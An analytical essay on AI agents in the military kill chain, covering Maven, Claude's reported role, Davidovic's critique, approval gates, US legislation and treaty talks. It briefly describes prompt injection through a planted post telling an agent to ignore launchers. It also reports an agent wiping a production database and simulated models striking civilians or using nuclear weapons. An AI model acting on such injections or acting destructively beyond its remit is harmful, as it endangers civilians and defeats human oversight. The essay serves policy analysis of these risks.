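On 13 January, the day after the Pentagon released the strategy, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a prize worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) wants an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group is running the contest with DIU and the Navy, wants commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge*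 (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX and xAI had entered.

Plain-language orders leave out details that a menu would require an operator to enter. Suppose a commander says, "Watch the northern road until dark and stay away from the hospital." A menu would make the operator specify how far to stay from the hospital, such as 500 metres. If an orchestrator handles the order instead, the model chooses the distance, and nobody knows what it is unless they check the drones' routes.

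### Claude's reported work inside Maven

Maven includes chat tools and tools for building agents. CSIS lists Maven Threads, which works on documents that a user uploads, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. CSIS doesn't report which of these tools staff used to prepare strikes on Iran.

Accounts of what Claude did there differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) treats it as an add-on, since Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models arrived. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Lyngaas's CNN article, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, goes further, citing sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential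 targets for commanders. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

These accounts may describe the same work. If the detection models mark 3,000 objects and Claude writes a summary that mentions 40, Claude has largely determined which objects an officer will think about, even though it identified none of them. People can reasonably disagree over whether that counts as recommending targets.

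According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on the BBC's story, the BBC's sources said Claude and other models also helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. Staff officers used to decide what to include in such reports and what to leave out. The commander in the truck case approved the strike from a brief of about that length.

None of these accounts describes Claude sending a drone for another look or moving a target to the next step of the chain on its own. They describe Claude assisting, though with work that comes close to the judgments linking one step to the next.

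MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon has since stopped using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that other models had already replaced it, including those from xAI, OpenAI and Google and openly published ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Staff who had learned where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong now have to learn the same about several other models.

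Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that would cut the labor per strike from four hours to just over 14 seconds. Sankar's company sells the system, and the reported claim leaves unclear which tasks count as planning, so his figures may exclude work by lawyers and damage estimators. If the new figure is roughly right, the planner doesn't have time to read a page about each target.

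### Chat assistants and agents that act

A chat assistant answers when someone asks. If an analyst types "What do we hold on this warehouse?", she gets the three-year-old entry and can see its age. She decided to ask, and she can ask something else.

An agent that watches feeds continuously, as Agent Network's agents are supposed to, starts the inquiry. The analyst sees the warehouse only if the agent flags it, and she may never learn that the agent also looked at a second truck and dropped it.

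An agent that tasks sensors goes further because it changes what evidence is collected. If it sends the only nearby drone after the truck, nobody gets pictures of the yard behind the warehouse, where people may be unloading food. An agent can also pass work to other agents. A damage-estimating agent might receive the phrase "army store, unoccupied" with no date, and its own task wouldn't require it to check the record.

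Palantir's demonstrations fall between assistance and action. CSIS describes one from March 2026 in which an agent received drone detections and recommended next steps. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant for courses of action and then moved parts of the plan forward in the same window.

### Davidovic's four features

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, makes the most developed case against agents that act in this way. She accepts that some agents may be compatible with human control, but she objects to language-model agents that combine data and manage the battle where people may be killed.

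Her main example is Lattice, a command system from the defence company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model, so her argument is about a system that armed forces could soon have. She argues that the four features that would make such a system attractive would also take judgment away from the people using it.

*Initiative* means the agent can act without step-by-step instructions and decide when to ask. If it is unsure of a target, it can send another sensor, try another kind of analysis or consult its record of similar cases.

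*Interpretation* means working out what messy and conflicting information means. In one of her cases, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker measures it at 38. In an older system, engineers would have to write a rule for that pair of sensors. An agent given the context that it is following trucks in a remote area can infer that the sensors are probably measuring the same vehicle with different delays and from different angles.

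That inference will often be right, and it saves the operator from looking for trucks that don't exist. It is also the first of the five integrating judgments, whether several reports concern the same object. If there were two trucks, one would be nearly 190 metres ahead of the other after a minute. Someone could notice this if the system kept two tracks, but the agent has merged them.

In another case, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Three cameras have picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes, and the agent returns a probability with its reasons. Software with goals fixed in advance could hardly handle such a request during an operation.

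Davidovic uses the hostage case mainly to show why commanders would want such an agent. But an answer good enough for one purpose can be dangerous for another. Suppose the hostage is in one of five trucks, and the agent gives the third a 70% chance of being the right one. That is a good reason to send a rescue team to the third truck. But if a commander takes the answer to mean that the other four are safe to attack, and attacks them, there is a 30% chance of hitting the hostage.

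A *goal-seeking* agent breaks an instruction into smaller aims and reorders them as things change, so it acts on its own restatement of the commander's intention. For example, an agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set its own aims for surveillance and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.

*Memory* means that past cases change how the agent treats new ones. For example, if its records show that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle, the agent might accept a less certain identification. Two situations that look the same to an officer could then lead to different results, and the officer could not easily tell whether the difference came from relevant past information or a mistake.

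Davidovic argues that these features together move two kinds of authority: the right and duty to form the beliefs behind a decision, and the power to make choices that carry moral and legal weight. She requires only that human judgment be part of an ordinary explanation of why the force hit this target and not another. Much of that explanation usually depends on how someone combined the data. She concludes that if an agent combined it, the judgment of the people nearby no longer explains the result.

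### When the agent determines whether to ask

In ordinary software, a setting determines when a person must review the output. Engineers might require a check on every detection below 80% confidence, and an inspector can read that rule and challenge it. An agent's instructions may include a similar rule, but Davidovic points out that a language model would still have to interpret what the rule requires.

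In the truck case, the drone crew knew they had lost sight of the truck for two minutes under a motorway bridge. An agent might have a record of nine earlier trucks that went under the same bridge and came out again. It could reasonably assume that the tenth truck to come out was the one that went in, and draw one unbroken line on the commander's map. The commander would then approve a strike on a truck that, as far as he could see, the force had followed all the way from the missile depot. He would be fully in the loop, but nobody would have asked him or anyone else about the two-minute gap.

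A staff officer's silence is easier to interpret than an agent's. If she raises no doubts, the commander can ask whether she checked the warehouse, and he may learn something if she hesitates. If an agent raises no doubts, it may have searched and found nothing, or it may have settled a doubt by itself, and the screen looks the same either way. A commander who rarely gets questions is also likely to conclude that there is little to question.

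The controller Lowrance and colleagues proposed also varies how much people review, but its rules are written down, so an officer can work out why one target got a full review and another did not. Davidovic's agent could change its standard from one target to the next because of something in its memory.

### Three objections

One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people have already exercised judgment by designing and testing the agent, and that some treaty negotiators accept this kind of control. She agrees that a person need not decide every step. But she argues that when human decisions are far enough removed from the outcome, the intentions of the developers and the commander no longer explain what happened, particularly if the agent has set its own smaller aims and revised them along the way.

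This reply is stronger for open-ended instructions than for narrow tasks. The engineers who described anti-radiation missiles for Patriot didn't foresee a Tornado with a faulty transponder, but investigators could still trace the shootdown to their description. Investigators might be able to do the same for an agent with complete logs, but it would be harder because a language model can give a different output when rerun on the same case.

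The second objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic replies that it would process too much, too fast and too unpredictably, so the supervisor would need another agent to help. The person would then judge whether the agents were performing normally, which is a different skill from judging whether a building is a school. Clubic reports that Palantir has already added AI agents as checkers since the Minab strike, to review a step in the targeting process that the company doesn't run. They could be valuable, because software that flags old records would address the error at Minab more directly than another person's approval would. Davidovic leaves open whether having people supervise such checkers would be enough.

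The last objection, and the one the Pentagon relies on most, is that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic responds by imagining a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that a man like the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the same type of gun as the killer. The officer leaves out a video that gives the accused an alibi, and the prosecutor charges him. Anyone asking why an innocent man was charged would look at what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor made the decision.

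The analogy fits a commander with a one-page brief well. It is unfair to agents in that the officer knew about the alibi, whereas an agent may not have searched for such evidence. It is also too generous, because the accused has a defence lawyer who will produce the video before anyone punishes him, while the people in the warehouse have no one to speak for them. The civil affairs officer comes closest to that role, but she isn't on the call.

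Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She calls a final sign-off "window-dressing" where agents have taken over the data. She advises governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it cannot work, and to develop new ways of testing agents, including tests with the people who use them. She also wants limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on what the judgment is for.

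That goes too far, because an approver with a poor brief can still catch a strike in the wrong town. An armed force that accepted the argument might also drop the approval and leave the agent in place. She recommends building parts of the controlling software that no language model interprets, which weakens her claim that the risk probably cannot be mitigated. A compulsory stop built this way would give people back the decision about when the agent must ask for approval, though they would still see only what the agent had gathered.

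### Human staffs also filter

An obvious reply to Davidovic is that commanders have always seen only a selection of the available information. In the truck case, people, not software, wrote the brief that left out the relief agency.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces plan air strikes, makes this point more broadly in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that planners, lawyers, analysts, commanders and pilots share control over an attack. A pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the target, relying on work that others did days before. If she is right, no single person ever had the complete control that critics of automation fear losing. Her argument also weakens Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance, reported by Lyngaas, that "humans make decisions", because the last decision is only part of the control over an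 attack.

Ekelhof is right about the truck, since nobody in that chain knew everything. But when the arrangement worked, it was because each link was a person who could refuse, answer a question or mention something nobody had asked about. Davidovic's standard fits this account fairly easily. Human judgments explain the strike if enough of the links are people, and replacing the people at several desks with one agent removes several of those links at once.

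Using one model for several jobs also removes some of the independence between checks. Suppose three officers handle a file in turn and each misses an out-of-date record 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only about 6% of the time. If one model does all three jobs and misses the record for the same reason each time, all three checks fail 40% of the time. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. Several people reviewed the Minab building over the years without updating the database.

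Minab is also the best argument for putting agents in the middle of the chain. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official database. An agent with access to both could have compared them in seconds for every target on the list. It could also have asked the civil affairs officer about every warehouse. These are the dull cross-checks that people skip most often, and an agent might do them reliably if its designers made them compulsory and gave it access to the right records.

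Others hope that agents will leave people free for the harder judgments. Stanley promises that the network will keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". That would require headquarters to keep the people. If the 50 planners in Sankar's example still had their two weeks and agents did the gathering, they would have four hours to consider doubts about each target. But Sankar presented the reduction from 50 planners to one as the achievement. In testimony, Stanley also measured success by the number of targets struck and by speed, citing a cut in the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours.

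### Tests of language models in command roles

Few public tests put language models in anything like a targeting role. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran three models then in use through 90 simulated crises in which they chose what to strike. All three attacked civilian objects at times. Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9, and the models accepted more civilian casualties as the crises went on. Newer models have replaced these, and a simulated crisis has no staff, lawyers or real consequences, so the rates mean little now. The gap between the models matters more, because it suggests that replacing one company's model with another's could change the risk to civilians even if every approval stayed in place.

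In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is weak evidence about how an agent would prepare a strike on a truck, because the models were acting as heads of government.

Evidence from outside the armed forces is more directly relevant to agents that work through many steps. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents did satisfactorily on short tasks but got much worse as tasks lengthened, because they planned badly, lost track of earlier information and built on their own mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 30 steps without an error only about 55% of the time. A kill chain with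 several sensors, two or three databases and a damage model could easily involve 30 steps.

According to Defense One, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues on theoretical grounds that a language model can do only so much computing for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. Handing calculations to a weapon model or a database avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't obviously help with judging whether two vague reports describe the same convoy.

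An enemy can also hide instructions in material that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Braga and colleagues cite tests on systems of cooperating agents in which some attacks worked every time when the system lacked adequate safeguards. Defense One suggests that Maven's open sources might include social media posts about enemy forces. A post saying to ignore the launchers in the next valley would make a human analyst more interested in the valley, but an agent might obey it.

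Agents can also do damage without enemy interference. Illia Pashkov, editor of The Agent Times, told Defense One about a company whose agent wiped a live production database. Unless people set them up carefully, agents cannot tell when they are making a mistake.

### Fixed approval gates in a Brazilian proposal

If an agent may not notice its own mistakes, the mechanism that stops it has to be outside the model. Braga and colleagues, at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, propose such a design for the country's three armed forces but have not yet built a prototype.

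An officer sends a request to a coordinating agent, which splits it among specialised agents. Each can use only the data and tools its job requires. One might correlate radar tracks with intercepted signals, while another compares possible responses. The agents return their recommendations with the evidence attached. A person must approve anything that would affect an operational or weapon system, and the agents may suggest attacks but not carry them out.

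The freedom given to language-model agents depends on the level of command. They have the most freedom in administration, where they can gather logistics, financial and maintenance data and write reports. At the strategic level they only produce analyses and scenarios. An operational agent can propose courses of action for the theatre commander's approval, and an agent attached to a single unit can only give alerts and suggestions.

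This answers part of Davidovic's worry about initiative, since no model determines whether the commander gets asked. But the commander still cannot see the choices the agents made before reaching the gate. Braga and colleagues want every recommendation to be traceable to its sources, but the trace would cover only the sources the agents used. For the truck, it would lead to a genuine database entry listing the warehouse as an army store. It would look complete, but it would leave out the civil affairs officer because no agent consulted her.

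An error about the warehouse might not pass through any approval gate. Records of who uses which building look like administrative data, which is where the agents have the most freedom. Agents can only write reports and analyses with such data, but one compiling a report on local buildings could treat the relief agency's tenancy as a duplicate and leave it out. The design would not require anyone to approve the report, because it would not directly affect any weapon or operational system, but staff who relied on it months later could put the warehouse on a target list.

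The proposed measures have a similar gap. Braga and colleagues would record how often people overrule the agents and how long approval takes, and count both as burdens of human oversight. A low overruling rate could mean that the agents are good or that the approvers have stopped checking. If managers treat approval time as a burden, they can improve the score by hurrying the approvers. Suppose evaluators planted 20 faulty recommendations among 400 and the approvers rejected five, all of them faulty. The overruling rate would be only 1.25%, but the approvers would have missed 15 of the 20 faults.

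An additional gate could come earlier, when a building is first added to a target list, with an approver who can see which sources the agents did not search. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command, which defends and attacks computer networks, decides where such gates belong by asking whether an agent can do each task alone or a person should still check it. For now a person stays in the loop on everything, and the command plans to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable.

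That approach carries the danger the officers in Gaza described, that people will drop checks because the system usually seems right. But someone at the command has to decide to remove each check, and an investigator could later ask that person why.

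## What laws, directives and treaty talks require people to decide

US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain the armed forces may use AI, as Lyngaas reported in May 2026. Article 57 also covers people who plan an attack, but leaves each force to decide who checks what. More specific rules come from Pentagon orders, bills before Congress and treaty talks in Geneva, and nearly all put the required human judgment at or near the engage step.

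### Directive 3000.09 and the weapon at the end of the chain

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which probably describes the Ukrainian drones that follow a locked target. The directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation, so a commander could argue that either ten minutes' thought or a setting someone entered last month meets the requirement.

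Some required decisions come long before any attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries must approve it again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Under the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and specify the reason, the system and the duration.

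The directive does not cover Maven because Maven does not fire weapons. At Minab, officers chose the coordinates and the Tomahawk apparently flew to them. The directive allows this use of a weapon, regardless of how old the file behind the coordinates was.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it does not specify any judgment that a person must make. The deadline fell in early September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version in the middle of that month, so the Pentagon had either missed the deadline or not published the update.

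The Joint Staff updated its targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60*, in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the newest edition the public can read is from 2018. Bloomberg reporters saw the latest text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A new chapter describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", but it leaves ethical guidelines for others to write.

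"Initiates actions" could apply to any link in the kill chain. A person who only monitors a program gives up little control when it sends a drone for a second look at a truck, but when it launches a missile, that person can only veto the launch, like the Patriot crews in automatic mode. Outsiders cannot tell which links the phrase covers until the Joint Staff publishes the chapter.

### What Congress has passed and what it is still considering

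The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 did little about targeting. Its section 1061 requires the notices about waivers and adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's reporting on lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. LawAI lists a steering committee on advanced AI and a common method for assessing AI models among the act's most notable AI provisions. The committee and the method may improve the software the Pentagon buys, but they don't require a person to make a decision at any step of the kill chain.

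The proposals for fiscal 2027 go further. They differ a good deal in where they would put a person in the kill chain. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them section by section.

| Proposal | Where a person must judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Senator Slotkin) | When an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, and before any nuclear launch | Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets |
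| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | One commander answers for each engagement "or class of engagements", and operators assess outputs for legality | How much time and information they need |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Wherever the software's output is uncertain or anomalous | Confident outputs that rest on old records |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Someone must be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force | Who checks the file before that |
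| House defence bill, section 1524 | The Pentagon must write rules for software that recommends or materially influences attacks | What those rules require |

The AI Guardrails Act lets the defence secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", provided that the system's error rate is no higher than that of human operators doing similar work. This condition does not limit the total number of errors. If trained operators misidentify 4% of targets and handle 50 a day, they make two mistakes a day. A system with the same error rate that handles 500 a day makes 20 and still qualifies. The test would also miss the error in the truck case if it measured only identification. The Senate's defence bill has the same prohibitions without the waiver.

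Section 1647 of that bill covers AI used in targeting as well as weapons. It requires "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to stop "the use of force by the system". That requirement is clear for a drone but much less clear for Maven, which uses no force itself, so a commander could stop only the strike he is about to approve. The definition also requires him to "understand the operational context of the weapon system". The bill would cover several of the integrating judgments if that context includes who has moved into the warehouse, but none of them if it means only the weapon's range and the terrain. Operators would at least have to train in questioning and overriding the software.

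The House section comes closest to covering the middle of the kill chain, because it would extend Directive 3000.09 to planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He says planning staffs have built-in checks and balances because they include many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how AI reaches a decision. In the same article, Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that lawmakers will not loosen restrictions fast enough as the software improves. The Pentagon would write the new rules itself, so weak ones could satisfy the section.

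Senator Schiff's phrase "class of engagements" could cover a setting such as Lavender's threshold for marking men as targets. A law that held one named commander accountable for that setting would at least identify who had lowered it, but it would not require anyone to review the men whom the lower threshold added to the target list.

None of this was law in late November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint bill, and called the prospects uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected a deal at the same time as one on defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate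 Armed Services Committee. Reed co-wrote the bill behind section 1647, so a similar provision could well return even if the section fails this winter.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group worked on a draft, known as the rolling text, that delegates revise from meeting to meeting. Its central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

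The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets after someone has activated them. People therefore have to use their judgment when they decide to activate the weapon and when they limit what it may do afterwards. The group's 2023 report listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits resemble the settings that a Patriot crew enters before anything appears on its radar, and they suit air defence and drones in open country quite well.

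The definition leaves a large gap. Software that finds people, ranks them and sends aircraft to kill them is an autonomous weapon if nobody approves each strike. If an officer spends 20 seconds confirming that each target is a man, the same software counts as decision support and falls outside the talks. A treaty on these terms could restrict a drone that hunts tanks in an empty field but not a system like Lavender. A wider definition is difficult because it might cover map software and databases, and because the talks work by consensus, so any one state can block a text.

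In November, states gave the expert group two years to "develop" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites a Reuters report that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to back a call to negotiate an instrument.

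Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It falls short of the one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that Human Rights Watch had asked for in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). But it goes further than the previous review conference, where states agreed to "consider proposals" over ten days in the following year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch said then that states could adopt a treaty through an independent process, as they did for antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. That route avoids the veto, but the countries that build the most advanced systems could stay away.

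### Britain's "meaningful human control"

Allied policies use similar words. The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective* describes the British government's reply in February 2024 to a parliamentary report on AI in weapons. The government stressed "meaningful human control", to be secured through training, and said people could not hand decisions such as those involving armed drones to machines. This leaves the judgment to the drone's operator and the chain of command above him. Software that picks out a combatant and waits for the operator to approve the shot would still comply, even if nobody could explain the choice. The policy may be changing. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets, but gives no details.

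War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western forces cannot maintain their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. It calls for allied governments to agree now on which judgments to leave to people. That would be more useful than adding another adjective to "human control", because a staff officer can check whether somebody reviewed the age of a record but not whether control was meaningful.

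### Anthropic's attempt to fix a decision point by contract

Early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to include safeguards in its contract, including one against fully automated strikes. According to Just Security, the Pentagon rejected the company's terms, designated it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that a company able to switch off a targeting system can affect a battle, though no voter chose that company. Trump's June memorandum accordingly directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Anthropic argued that a model's maker knows where the model fails. Congress had also set no explicit limit of the kind the company wanted, so without the clause the only limit was Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive.

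If Anthropic had won, the clause would have required a person at the engage step. Claude reportedly worked on earlier steps in Maven, sifting data and helping write one-page reports for commanders. A ban on fully automated strikes would have allowed that work.

A contract also binds only one supplier. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn court filing that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven. The work helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

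By May the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in court, and the Pentagon has since stopped using Claude. The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses this rule, which many people regard as a response to the dispute. Even if Anthropic won in court, the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept the clause. Other suppliers now know that asking for a similar clause may lose them Pentagon business.

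### "AI is not making lethal decisions"

The Pentagon tells its critics that people already make every lethal decision. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a department official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, recalls leaving a lot of information "on the floor" because he had too few analysts. Software that reads it all gives a commander more information to judge with, and the commander remains legally responsible for the strike. Ross Coffman, who led the Yuma tests, says that China and Russia are among the states trying to replace people altogether.

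There is a good argument for requiring a person to approve every strike. The rule is simple, applies to any software and identifies who is accountable. The Minab inquiry gives the argument some support, because the analyst's 2019 remarks were the kind of information that does not get passed on.

A commander can be accountable for a decision without having thought about it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House, held a hearing on the issue on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes. Oliverio's report of the hearing contains a short answer to Hegseth: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Davidovic's objection to a final sign-off is similar, but the hearing's point concerns evidence, because even people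 who think approval can be a safeguard need some way to tell when it has been one.

Just Security asks how much time, information and independence operators need, and whether people who validate hundreds of recommendations in a hurry can judge them independently. The Pentagon's figures do not settle this, because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many approvers there were or how many approvals dated from before the war. At 2,000 targets in 96 hours, a single commander working without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each, while twenty commanders on 12-hour shifts would have had about 29 minutes. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to question officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The Democrats who will run the committees from January have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, so they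 may well ask these questions.

### Records that would show a judgment

*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) states that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If the Pentagon does not know whether software proposed a target, it cannot show what the approver added to the decision.

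Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams that write software with AI have had to record the models, versions and main datasets they used. They must also treat the output as unverified, and a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Some of the bills in Congress would apply similar requirements to targeting. Senator Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and the House section would require auditability and traceability. Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what those records must contain.

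The most important item in the file is a copy of what the approver saw, including the date of each record and any warnings. Without it, an investigator cannot distinguish an officer who ignored a warning from one whose screen did not show it. It is still unclear which happened at Minab. The file should also list which databases the software searched, which candidates it dropped, any questions the approver asked, who answered them and what changed. The force also has to keep records of refused strikes, because an archive of only approved strikes does not show which approvers refused any.

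The time an officer spends on a file is easy to log but can be misleading, since he can leave the file open while doing something else. Written reasons can become boilerplate, though a search for identical wording would quickly find repeated sentences.

A better test is whether information changes decisions. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets reach a headquarters, and 100 of them carry a warning that the intelligence is old. If commanders approve 97% of the targets without warnings and 96% of those with them, the warnings made almost no difference. If they approve only 60% of those with warnings, they were taking the warnings into account. But commanders might also approve 96% because an analyst had checked each doubtful building that morning. Reviewers therefore need to read the log of questions together with the approvals.

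Inspectors could audit a campaign of 13,000 targets by reading a random sample of 130 files. If a fifth of those files showed no sign that anyone had examined the evidence, the share across the whole campaign would probably be between 13% and 27%. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed auditing at the September hearing. The inspectors would need security clearance and independence from the command that chose the targets.

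Officers may ask fewer questions if they know a prosecutor could read them, and a force that fears war-crimes cases has a reason to keep sparse records. The US Air Force handles a similar problem after crashes by running a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak under a promise of confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation that can lead to punishment. A targeting audit could follow the safety model and report only patterns, such as warnings that nobody opened, while legal investigations dealt with individual strikes.
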